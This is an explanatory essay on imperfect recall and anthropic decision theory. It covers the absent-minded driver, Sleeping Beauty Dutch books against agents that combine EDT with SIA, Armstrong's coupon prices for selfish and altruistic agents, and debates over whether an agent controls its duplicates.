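*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his journey home. He lives off the second highway exit, and getting home is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. His program therefore receives the same input at both exits, so he can't plan to treat them differently.

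If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* finds the maximum expected payoff by setting its derivative, 4 − 6p, to zero. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

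Now suppose he is following this plan and comes to an exit. He passes the first exit on every trip and reaches the second on two trips out of three, so 60 per cent of the exits he comes to are first exits. SIA gives the same figure. He then considers switching to a new probability p from here on. The new plan is worth 4p − 3p² if he is at the first exit and 4 − 3p if he is at the second, for an average of

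0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

Keeping to 2/3 is worth 1.6, but switching to 1/3 is worth 1.8. He seems to have a reason to abandon his plan, although he always knew he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed. Yet a driver who used 1/3 at every exit would average only 1 per trip.

If he switched to 1/3, he would reach the second exit less often, so he should be 75 per cent confident of being at the first. The best probability would then be 1/2, and he would want to switch again. The only probability he would never want to change is 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when calculated in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein concluded that someone may want to abandon the best plan on reconsidering it, and that the plan they would keep may not be the best.

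### Choosing at one exit only

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, quote their main claim, which is that a driver at one exit can determine what he does there but not what he does at the other, "where he isn't". So he should hold the other exit at 2/3 and compare his two acts at this one:

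| Where he is | Probability | Exit now | Continue now |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 0.6 | 0 | 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 |
| Second exit | 0.4 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The two acts are worth the same, so he has no reason to change his plan. The figure of 1.8 came from assuming that a new probability would apply at this exit and any later one, but not at an earlier one. But if he is at the second exit, he reasoned the same way at the first, and Aumann, Hart and Perry add that he knows this.

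Piccione and Rubinstein doubted that this is the only correct way to reason. They asked what "mysterious psychic process" would convince the driver that a change he makes now is no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later. An evidential decision theorist would make the same objection to a CDT agent that defects against its twin.

They also proposed a test in which the driver really can control the later exit. At each exit, a program calculates his probability of continuing. He can type Y to accept its answer, or N to replace the program with one that uses a different fixed probability from then on. If the program's answer is 2/3 and the replacement uses 1/3, typing N is worth 1.8 and typing Y is worth 1.6. But the option of typing N also changes the best plan he can make in the bar. A driver who types N a quarter of the time gets 1.375 on average, slightly more than 4/3,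 whereas one who always types N gets 1. The new option gives him a better plan than he had before, so his wish to type N doesn't show that planning and acting conflict.

Another puzzle remains even if he never changes his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein report an observation by Grove and Halpern that the driver values the trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 when he reaches an exit. On the road he would refuse 4/3 to abandon the trip, though he would have thought that offer fair before he left. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) say in *The Forgetful Passenger* that an absent-minded person's probabilities may change even when no new information arrives. In their example, a car has an even chance of leaving the road at each of two exits. A ticket that pays $1 if the car gets past the first exit is worth 50 cents at the start. At an exit, a passenger who uses SIA values it at 67 cents, because trips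 that pass the first exit include two exits and so count twice.

### Why the best plan is stable for a causal agent

The driver's case is an instance of a general result about agents whose choices can depend only on their present input. Piccione and Rubinstein proved the result in their original paper.

Let F(s) be the number of times the agent can expect to be in situation s. Let Q(s, a) be the expected final result if it does a there and follows its policy everywhere else. Suppose it changes its policy on one input by moving a tiny probability ε from act b to act a. The value of the whole policy then changes by about

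ε · Σ F(s) · [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)],

summed over the situations in which it receives that input. SIA gives each of these situations a probability proportional to F(s). The sum is therefore a positive multiple of the advantage that a CDT agent using SIA would see in doing a instead of b. If the best policy sometimes does b, this advantage can't be positive, because the change would then improve the best policy. So the agent never finds an act better than the ones its policy already recommends.

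For the driver, F is 1 at the first exit and p at the second. Continuing is better than exiting by 4 − 3p at the first exit and worse by 3 at the second. The sum weighted by F is (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p, which is the derivative he set to zero in the bar.

The result depends on several conditions, one of which is that the agent can randomise. If the driver can't, neither of his two plans is stable. His best plan is always to continue, but under that plan, when he is at an exit, he is equally likely to be at either one, and exiting looks better, with an expected payoff of 2 against 1. If he plans always to exit, he must be at the first exit, and continuing would bring him home.

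He also has to use SIA. If he instead divides the probability of each trip equally among the exits he reaches on it, as SSA does, then under the best plan he is 2/3 confident that he is at the first exit. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he would want to continue every time.

Every run of the program must also value the final result in the same way, which rules out duplicates that each want money for themselves. Each decision point must belong to exactly one group of points that the agent can't tell apart. This condition would fail for a driver who recognises the first exit when he is there but can't tell at the second exit which one it is. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* relaxes this condition and constructs a case in which the best plan is not stable.

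### Stable plans that are not the best

The best policy is stable, but so are some bad ones. If the driver's payoffs are changed to 2 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 10 for the motel, he should always continue. But if he expects to exit every time, he knows that he is at the first exit, where leaving gives him 2. If he continues, he expects to leave at the second exit and get 0. A CDT agent using SIA therefore exits and has no reason to change his policy.

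Continuing with probability 1/10 is also stable, but it is worth only 1.9, less than any other policy. The sum in the proof is zero wherever a small change in the policy makes no difference, which can happen at the worst policy as well as the best. A UDT1.1 agent compares whole policies and picks the one worth 10. The causal agent needs another way to settle on the best policy, such as agreeing on it in the bar.

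However, *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that even approximating the best plan is computationally hard in general, so it turns to stable policies. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that AI and team agents should judge each change by its effect on the value of the whole game from the start, even if they can only change what they do now. An agent that judges from its present situation onward would need probabilities for situations its policy never reaches, and those probabilities are undefined.

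An agent can also plan to forget. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, Halpern and Pass (2014) assume that computation lowers an agent's payoff, so an agent can rationally choose to forget. They find that, under natural assumptions, the strategies that are optimal in advance are then the same as those the agent would keep on reconsideration. *Conditional Recall* (2025) gives one player a single chance to forget selected actions or become absent-minded, and treats that decision as another move in the game.

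### Predictors and imperfect copies

A CDT agent can take one box in Newcomb's problem if it thinks it may be the predictor's simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far this idea extends.

The argument begins with a predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time. She might toss a coin, then decide at random whether to fill the opaque box if it lands heads, and simulate the agent if it lands tails. The agent makes one choice on heads and two on tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. Under SIA, the agent assigns a 1/3 probability to being the simulation, so taking one box is better by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. The same approach can lead an updating agent to pay in counterfactual mugging, if Omega simulates it and the simulation cares about the real agent's money.

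Their harder example is a prisoner's dilemma between the twins Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora has to choose twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only Theodora defects. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability

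1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This is the probability we would get if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times, did what most of the simulations did with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. Over two wakings there would be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so under SIA Dorothea should be 6/7 confident that she is a simulation. If she then follows CDT, three policies are stable:

| Chance of cooperating | Value beforehand |
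|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy available to her, and the second is the worst.

But nobody in the story is running simulations, so Dorothea has no obvious reason to believe that she is probably in one. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that acts exactly as it does. They also prove that the details of the imagined simulations don't affect which policies are stable. If Theodora ran a fourth simulation and ignored it, Dorothea's confidence that she was simulated would rise from 6/7 to 8/9, but the same three policies would still be stable. That makes these probabilities look more like weights that produce the right choice than beliefs about where Dorothea is.

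Cooper and colleagues extend the method to any case in which the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. The method can fail when that behaviour changes abruptly, for example when a predictor fills the box only for agents who are certain to take one box. They show that for some problems of this kind, no reasonable theory of self-location makes CDT compatible with the best policy.

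### Counting duplicates twice

An EDT agent counts the results of its duplicates' choices, and SIA gives more weight to worlds with more duplicates. An agent that uses both EDT and SIA therefore counts its duplicates once in the payoffs and again in the probabilities.

The philosopher Rachael Briggs turned this into a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* sets it out using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty can take one bet on Sunday, before the coin toss, and another each time she wakes. With convenient figures, the payoffs are:

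| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +$17 | −$14 |
| Bet on waking | −$19, once | +$6, twice |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 on average, so she takes it. When she wakes, SIA gives heads a probability of 1/3. As an EDT agent, she reasons that if the coin landed tails and she takes the waking bet now, she takes it at both wakings. She values it at 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12 = $1.67 and accepts. Together, the two bets lose her $2 whether the coin landed heads or tails.

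If she counted her duplicates only once, she would refuse the second bet. A CDT agent using SIA counts only the $6 from the present waking and values the bet at −$2.33. An EDT agent that keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 values it at −$3.50. The absent-minded driver makes a similar double-counting mistake if he combines EDT with SIA. He maximises (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p) and continues with probability 0.53 instead of 2/3.

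In a case from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, an agent gives a mathematical statement a probability of 1/2, then consults a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time. The calculator reports that the statement is true. Suppose 1,000 duplicates of the agent each consult their own calculator and care about their combined winnings. If the statement is true, about 990 see "true", and if it is false, about 10 do.

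Each duplicate that sees "true" can risk $1,000 to win $1. Judged in advance, the policy of accepting has an expected value of 0.5 × $990 − 0.5 × $10,000 = −$4,505. An EDT agent that has updated to 99 per cent confidence that "true" is correct calculates 0.99 × $990 − 0.01 × $10,000 = $880 and accepts. It should refuse odds longer than 99 to 1, but it will accept odds up to 99 × 99, or 9,801, to 1.

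### Giving up SIA is not enough

An EDT agent could avoid these losses by using the most cautious form of SSA, in which its reference class contains only observers with exactly the same evidence as its own. It then rules out worlds where nobody has that evidence and makes no other adjustment. In Briggs's example, the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

Vincent Conitzer showed in 2015 that this agent is vulnerable too. According to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, his Dutch book relies on wakings that differ only in some irrelevant detail. Beauty then has different evidence at each waking but still makes the same decision.

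Adding coloured rooms to Briggs's bets shows how this works. If the coin lands heads, Beauty wakes once, in a red or blue room chosen at random. If it lands tails, she wakes once in each. Suppose she sees red. She sees red at some point in half of the heads cases and all of the tails cases, so even the cautious rule lowers the probability of heads to 1/3. The colour doesn't affect the bet, so she expects to make the same decision in a blue room. She again values the bet at $1.67, accepts it, and loses $2 overall, while a CDT agent using SIA still refuses it.

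The cautious rule can also count duplicates too few times. In another example from the same post, ten people enter a room and a coin toss decides whether one of them, picked at random, or all ten will wear red jackets. Everyone in a red jacket can take a bet that pays $5 if only one person has a jacket and costs $1 if all ten do. Before the coin toss, accepting is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25 to each person. Someone who sees she has a red jacket, follows the cautious rule and cares only about her own money still gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, so she values the bet at $2 and accepts. Under SIA, she would give a single jacket a probability of only 1/11 and refuse.

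### DiGiovanni's defence of updating

DiGiovanni argues in the post that an EDT agent using SIA avoids Briggs's trap if it can foresee it. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, her best act is to commit to taking only the first bet. EDT recommends this, whatever she would believe on waking.

If she can't commit herself beforehand, she has to decide when she wakes. She then thinks tails is twice as likely as heads, and she knows that her choice is correlated with the one at her other waking. DiGiovanni sees nothing wrong with acting on both beliefs. The two bets together guarantee a loss, but that doesn't show that taking the second was a mistake, since by then she can't undo the first. He also sees no reason for her to keep giving heads and tails equal weight, as she did on Sunday. He takes the same view of counterfactual mugging, where an agent should commit to paying if it can but need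 not pay if it hasn't committed.

DiGiovanni also objects that if Beauty should use SIA when she follows CDT but not when she follows EDT, then the probability she gives heads depends on her decision theory. It also depends on whether she is selfish, as the red jackets show. He calls this a "bizarrely ad hoc" way to form beliefs. People who are unsure which decision theory is right would not know what probability to give heads.

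The calculator example gives this argument some support. With 1,000 duplicates, at least one sees "true" whether or not the statement is true, so an EDT agent that follows the cautious rule still gives the statement a 50 per cent probability after reading a calculator that is almost always right. The agent bets correctly, but few people would accept that 50 per cent describes what it has learned.

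### Replies to the defence

One commenter compared SIA and EDT to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds red before blue and one that adds blue before red. Either recipe works, but someone who follows both and adds red twice doesn't get purple. Similarly, we can account for Beauty's extra waking in her probabilities or in her payoffs, but not in both.

DiGiovanni answered that the recipes have the same aim, whereas SIA is a rule for belief and EDT a rule for choice. He also rejected the assumption that the aim is to do what would have been best in advance. The comparison explains why the bets lose money, but it gives someone who doesn't already accept that standard no reason to follow the earlier plan. An updateless agent can agree with DiGiovanni about the probability of heads and still refuse the bet, because it doesn't choose by that probability.

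Another commenter argued that an agent that expects its later self to update, and to choose badly by its present standards, has a reason to make itself updateless now. The commenter added that most agents might eventually descend from ones that had done this, and that it would be strange if updating were correct but hardly any agents did it. DiGiovanni replied that, unlike those descendants, he is not bound by a predecessor's decision. He agreed that an agent should sometimes become updateless, but said it should start from the beliefs it has when it makes the change.

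The commenter then asked why the agent should start from those beliefs. An agent that decides at forty to become updateless could reason that it would have done so at fifteen if it had understood the arguments, and could act as though it had become updateless then. DiGiovanni saw no mistake to correct. He wrote that a hypothetical earlier self might have preferred a different plan, but "that's just not my perspective".

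## Must an agent care about the duplicates it chooses for?

Under UDT, an agent considers what its duplicates would do if its program returned a given output, but how much their gains and losses matter depends on its utility function. A reader of *SUDT* illustrated this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which humanity's survival is at stake. The reader imagined someone who cares only about the world she actually inhabits and so picks the option that saves it, although the same policy dooms humanity in the other 999 cases out of 1,000. The post's author replied that an agent's values are part of the decision problem and that a decision theory isn't meant to constrain them, so even someone who preferred doom would get advice on how to bring it about.

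An agent can therefore follow UDT without caring about its duplicates. But its attitude to them affects what it should do, and Armstrong's anthropic decision theory shows how much.

### What a coupon is worth

In Armstrong's theory, Sleeping Beauty uses the coin's ordinary 50 per cent chance and never asks which waking she is probably in. He relies on three principles instead:

- An agent can commit itself to a later decision, unless its later self won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences.
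- The history of a problem doesn't matter. If the agents, choices, results and probabilities are the same, the decisions should be the same too.
- If two problems allow the same joint decisions, and each agent values the results in the same way, the agents should decide the same way in both.

A causal decision theorist could object that the last principle lets Beauty treat her duplicate's decision as changing with her own. Armstrong answers that only selfish agents need the principle, and that they can think of it as a deal each of them would want everyone to keep.

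Now suppose that at every awakening, a machine offers Beauty a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If the price is x, she loses x once on heads and gains 1 − x twice on tails. The most she should pay depends on what she cares about:

- A Beauty devoted to a cause, such as making paperclips, gives it all her winnings. Both gains on tails count, so the coupon is worth ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 3x/2. She pays up to £2/3, or about 67p.
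- A total utilitarian adds up everyone's wellbeing. The sum is the same, so she also pays up to £2/3.
- An average utilitarian divides that total by the number of people, and counts her two wakings as two people. The coupon is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, so she pays up to 50p.
- A selfish Beauty cares about no other version of herself. She pays up to 50p or 67p, depending on what "herself" means.

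At a price of 60p, the total utilitarian expects to gain 10p and the average utilitarian expects to lose 10p.

In the standard version, Beauty can do these calculations on Sunday and commit herself then. But in the incubator version, nobody exists before the coin toss, so Armstrong uses the principle about history to treat the people the incubator creates as if an earlier Beauty had planned for them.

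A Beauty who pays 67p bets as if tails had a probability of 2/3, as SIA implies, and one who pays 50p bets like a follower of SSA. An observer who saw only her bets couldn't tell whether her beliefs or her attitude to her duplicates explained them. The average utilitarian's price rises to 57p if she includes one outsider in the average, and to 65p if she includes ten. Armstrong compares this dependence on outsiders to a familiar difficulty with SSA, whose probabilities change with the choice of reference class.

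Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, suggests a case in which it makes sense for Beauty to average over her own wakings, which may otherwise seem odd. She takes her winnings in chocolate, eats it immediately, and values only the memory of the pleasure. On tails the drug erases one of the two memories, so the second helping adds nothing she values.

### Two ways of being selfish

In that 2011 post, Armstrong assigned the selfish Beauty only one price, 50p. She loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails, whatever her duplicate gets. The average utilitarian has the same gains and losses, so Armstrong concluded that both should make the same choice.

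Dai considered a selfish Beauty in the incubator who learns that she is in Room 1, which is occupied however the coin lands, and can then buy a ticket paying $1 on heads. Before learning her room, she would plan to pay up to 67 cents, because on tails she has an even chance of being in Room 2, where she would lose nothing. Once she knows, she will pay only 50 cents. Armstrong accepted this. Learning her room changes what she wants as well as what she believes, because on tails she used to value the average of the two rooms and now values only her own. Someone could exploit this change unless she keeps to her earlier plan.

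Dai thought the rule for selfish agents also failed in everyday cases. Suppose experimenters toss a fair coin, tell 99 people how it landed and tell one person the opposite. Someone who hears "heads" should pay up to 99 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads. But if she averages only over people who heard what she heard, a ticket bought for x dollars counts as 1 − x on heads and −x on tails, so she pays at most 50 cents, as if she had heard nothing. Armstrong replied that averaging over all 100 people gives 99 cents. Dai answered that the rule averaged only over the people she might be.

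By 2017, Armstrong had separated two kinds of selfishness. He called the duplicates Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Heads creates one of them, with equal chances, and tails creates both. From Sleeping Beauty's point of view, buying the coupon is worth:

| World | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
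| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

The physically selfish Beauty cares about one body and is indifferent to a world without it. Her average is ½ − 3x/4, so she pays up to 67p. The psychologically selfish Beauty also ignores Snow White when they both exist, but if only Snow White exists, she counts that identical mind as herself. Her average is ½ − x, so she pays up to 50p.

In a 2014 LessWrong discussion, a reader asked why anyone should care about a lookalike only in worlds where they don't exist themselves. Armstrong replied that there was no "should" involved and that this was simply a set of values. He compared it to the case of a man who learns that one of his future duplicates will join a silly religion and decides that the other is his true self.

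The same reader described a Beauty who averages over everyone she might be and ignores worlds that contain no such person. She will pay 50p at first, but 67p once she learns her name, whichever name it is. Armstrong thought this preference was incoherent because it combined parts of both kinds of selfishness. He believes that selfishness isn't a stable concept, and that agents who can change their definition of it will want to.

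### Agents that are not identical

The coupon prices depend on the assumption that duplicates must decide alike. To cover agents that differ, Armstrong defines a "linking" as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. For example, if identical twins in the prisoner's dilemma both believe that they will choose the same act, they both cooperate, which makes the belief true. The belief that they will choose opposite acts is not self-confirming, because it leads both twins to defect.

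An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds.

In Armstrong's example, two agents are devoted to the same cause, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5p more. They can safely assume that they will decide alike at any price below £2/3 or above £2/3 + 5p. Between those prices, acting on the assumption can make it false. At 68p, an agent who made the assumption would expect buying to cost the cause 2p. She would still buy if she liked the colour, because it would be worth an extra 5p to her, but would refuse if she didn't. Without the assumption, neither agent would buy.

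Some pairs of agents have several possible linkings and disagree about which is best. Armstrong leaves this bargaining problem open, so he doesn't claim that his theory is ideal for agents that differ. He also notes that altruists and selfish agents who follow the theory may have no linking, since they would choose differently even if they all believed they would choose alike. What each of these agents wants therefore helps determine whether it can choose for the other.

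### Ten dollars for a million

In a simple example from Slepnev, someone makes two copies of an agent, then asks one to pay $10 so that the other can get a million. Slepnev thought the copy should obviously pay, because the agent would have committed to paying before being copied.

Even a selfish agent would make that commitment if it expected to become either copy with equal probability, because the commitment has an expected value of ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $10 = $499,995. But after the copying, the payer gets nothing back. The other copy has no decision to make, so the payer can't cooperate with it as the twins do with each other.

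A commenter on Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* described a case in which one copy must choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, an egoist wants its future copy to give the other copy the two units. Afterwards, the copy takes the one unit for itself if it is still an egoist. The original egoist would therefore want to turn itself into some other kind of agent before being copied.

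Slepnev's argument relies on an earlier self who would become both copies. Suppose instead that a builder runs the agent's program on a second machine, starting it with invented memories, and then asks the original for $10 so that this duplicate can have the million. The original's earlier self expected to become only the original, so if it was selfish, it would have committed to refusing.

Armstrong's treatment of the incubator lets agents act as if they had a common ancestor. This can coordinate agents that already care about each other, but it doesn't give a selfish agent a reason to start caring. The treatment requires the real and imagined cases to have the same utilities, and Armstrong's principle of commitment excludes copies with different preferences. Selfish copies have different preferences because each wants the gain for itself.

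The original may still have another reason to pay. If it values a dollar for the duplicate at more than 1/100,000 of a dollar for itself, paying $10 to get the duplicate $1 million is worthwhile. A little concern for the duplicate is enough to justify paying, so the example doesn't show that the agent must care about both equally.

Selfish agents can also have reason to pay if chance decides which of them is asked. Suppose the builder tosses a fair coin to choose the machine. Before the toss, a shared policy of paying has an expected value of $499,995 for each machine, so two selfish agents that choose policies by their expected value at that point will pay, even though they have no common past. If the builder always asks the original, the same policy costs the original $10 and brings it nothing.

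### Can an updateless agent be selfish?

The selfish agents in these examples each want things for "me", so they would express their preferences in the same words but want different things. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists who both believe in "my country, right or wrong" but live in different countries.

This kind of preference is hard to write into UDT. In a comment on *SUDT*, Dai argued that UDT is incompatible with selfishness because the copies of a UDT agent agree on how much copy 1 matters relative to copy 2, whereas each copy of a human would normally care more about itself. For this reason, Dai was no longer sure that UDT handles counterfactual mugging correctly.

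*Where do selfish values come from?* describes three ways to build a selfish agent. Its utility could depend on its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a theoretical learning agent that no computer could run exactly. It could have a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of itself. Or it could start by caring about everyone, then stop caring about anyone who hadn't observed what it had.

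An agent that values its perceptions, or narrows its concern as it learns, refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, so it would rewrite itself if it foresaw the problem. An agent with a fixed self-description avoids this, but humans aren't born with one. A commenter suggested that an agent needs only a way of pointing to itself, much as a memory address refers to whatever the computer using it stores there. This explains how a brain can be selfish without a self-description. But if someone copies the pointer to another machine, it points to that machine, and the copies want different things again.

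Dai then asked what a human with selfish values should do if she notices this problem. She could freeze her present values, or decide that letting observations change them was a mistake and return to her earlier values. If she returned to the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. Dai didn't know which option was right.

A selfish utility function must also assign a value to worlds where the agent doesn't exist. Usually any constant will do, because it cancels out when the agent compares its options. But if the choice affects whether the agent exists, the constant can change which option the agent prefers. *SUDT* counts this against using selfish utilities to justify updating, since nothing in ordinary updating corresponds to that constant.

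### From anthropic problems to ethical ones

Dai wrote in *Torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher* (2009) that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". He used an example that Bostrom had devised as an objection to SIA. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. SIA makes the larger universe a trillion times more probable, so a philosopher tells the physicists not to bother with the experiment that would decide between the theories.

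Dai supposed that the experiment costs $1, and that if the physicists skip it and the smaller universe is real, a power plant built on the wrong theory will kill someone. An updateless agent gives each theory a weight of one half. But its program runs about a trillion times as often in the larger universe, so a policy of skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills. The agent therefore has to decide whether many tiny benefits can outweigh a death, and no longer has to ask which universe it is probably in.

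Armstrong treats a similar case as a bet. In his version, the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger contains a trillion trillion. A total utilitarian will bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one, because that many philosophers win if the larger universe is the real one. Armstrong says the selfish philosopher will bet at even odds, but by his own definitions this is true only of a psychologically selfish philosopher. A physically selfish one would bet like the total utilitarian.

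He does the same with the doomsday argument, in which a follower of SSA concludes that humanity will probably die out soon, because she is more likely to be one of few humans than one of many. Suppose an average utilitarian can choose between a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives and one that pays £1 if an unrelated, equally probable event occurs. She prefers the unrelated coupon, because if humanity survives, the average is taken over more people and her £1 raises it less. If survival has a 50 per cent chance and would make the total number of humans ten times larger, she values the unrelated coupon 5.5 times as highly. She has no unusual belief about doom, though she chooses as if she expected it. A total utilitarian would be indifferent between the coupons.

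One reader of Dai's post complained that UDT "pushes the buck to unspecified 'preference'". Dai replied that the connection is informative, because someone with a firm view about SIA thereby learns something about her own values. She could adjust her morality to fit her view of probability, do the reverse, or decide that the two shouldn't be so closely connected. Dai had wavered between the first two. Armstrong's coupons partly support him, since they show exactly which attitude goes with which price, but they provide no reason to hold one attitude over another.

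Another critic said that UDT mostly hides the problem. The critic argued that someone who went through many copying experiments would observe definite frequencies, so at least some of these questions must have factual answers. Dai answered with a thought experiment in which each round begins with one person, A, and adds two copies, B and C. All three guess whether they are A. Each then learns the answer, and an extra copy of each correct guesser gets a cake. The experimenter deletes everyone except A and starts again. The survivor remembers being A every time, but "not A" is the better guess because it earns two cakes a round instead of one. The critic objected that deleting observers to change the frequency was cheating.

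Another reader of the 2009 post cared only about what happened in the real world. Dai replied that if this reader expected to face cases like counterfactual mugging, he should want his future self to care about other worlds, since that would make his present self better off. This reason depends on the present self gaining from the change. It doesn't apply when a builder asks the original to pay $10 for a stranger with invented memories, because no earlier self of the original would have gained by making it care.

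## Is an agent in control of its duplicates, or answerable for them?

An agent that cares nothing for its duplicate may still seem to decide what the duplicate does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that this is a real kind of control. He imagines a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy it, move the copy far away, and give both machines the same inputs: a room, a whiteboard and some markers. As in the twin prisoner's dilemma, each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself.

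If the AI wants certain words to appear on its twin's whiteboard, it only has to write them on its own. If someone offers it ten million dollars to make the boards differ, it will fail whatever it tries. Each machine can write whatever it likes, though both always write the same thing, and Carlsmith does not think either is the other's puppet.

Carlsmith connects control over duplicates with free will. Suppose the program was copied on Monday and both machines choose on Friday. Monday's state and the program already determine Friday's answer. Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if earlier events determine it. Carlsmith agrees, and infers that whoever chooses freely on Friday also settles what Monday's state was always going to produce. The choice doesn't change Monday's state. But in a deterministic world the future is just as fixed as the past, and we still think we control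 it by choosing.

A causal decision theorist can accept that the boards will match but deny that this amounts to control. Carlsmith replies on practical grounds that an agent 99 per cent sure its twin will defect, if it holds that probability fixed, values cooperating at $10,000, even though it will get a million dollars if it cooperates.

Others had made similar claims. The philosopher John Leslie wrote in 1991 of "quasi-causation": if you have a perfect clone and kill a bird with a stone, you ensure that your clone kills one too. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares argue that an agent free to cooperate or defect controls its algorithm, and therefore controls the algorithm its twin runs.

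### The person and the algorithm

In his 2022 notes on Carlsmith's essay, Soares described the matter differently. If two copies are exactly alike and see exactly the same things, he thinks "you" refers to both, and there is no further fact about which one is you. The same person is acting in two places, so nobody is controlling a distant body by moving a nearby one.

Most agents that choose alike are not exact copies. Soares uses the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. He and Carlsmith might reason in the same way and both go for the stag. But if they each had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, with a bonus for drawing the same thing, they would probably draw different things. They share only a small decision algorithm, which determines both men's choices in the stag hunt without either man controlling the other.

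Soares compares this to two calculations. One person checks whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the answer. Later, someone else tests whether 1331 is prime, which includes the same division as a step. It would be odd to say the longer calculation caused the bet. Soares describes himself as "a longer calculation than The Algorithm", so he finds it similarly odd to blame himself for the full box if the predictor filled it after examining only the algorithm.

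Carlsmith asked Soares whether he controls the algorithm's output. Soares replied that the algorithm controls his output, since he can't make it take two boxes. He allowed that the distinction nearly disappears for someone still undecided about Newcomb's problem, because so much of that person's character goes into the answer. Carlsmith suspected that their disagreement was partly about how best to talk, and they agree about what will happen with exact copies. The distinction matters more for duplicates with different memories, since sharing a fragment of reasoning is a poor basis for calling them one person.

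Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, offers an account that doesn't require the agent to identify with its duplicates. In it, the particular physical agent still makes the choice, but more counts as an effect of its act. The effects include everything caused by the output of the agent's computation, wherever a physical system at least approximately runs that computation.

Drescher's example is a single prisoner's dilemma between himself and Yudkowsky. At some level of abstraction they both run the same computation, which is why both can win. But each man wants points for himself, and the shared computation favours neither. So instead of identifying himself with that computation, Drescher prefers to say that if he cooperates, Yudkowsky will too, and to count Yudkowsky's cooperation among the consequences of his own. He regards this as another way of stating timeless decision theory, with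 the same recommendations. This formulation suits duplicates with invented memories, because the agent can ask whether its choice affects them without first deciding whether they are "me".

### Does faring well make an act rational?

Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that an act may be a mistake even if the disposition it expresses affects how others treat the agent. Suppose you can pay a blackmailer $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and you will never be in this position again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz answers that you have already received one, and nothing you do now will change that.

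He accepts that selfish agents who follow FDT often do better on average than selfish agents who follow CDT. But among people who face the demand, those who pay do better. An engineer who knows what situations an agent will meet should use the average to choose which disposition to build into it, but the average doesn't show that refusing is the rational act.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, adds that an agent that bound itself to take one box would later carry out its plan without deciding anything. He also doubts that one-boxers do better overall, and describes Newcomb's Revenge. The transparent box again holds $1,000, but the demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she found that the agent would take two boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes. Agents who would have taken one box in the original get $1,000, and the others get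 $1,001,000.

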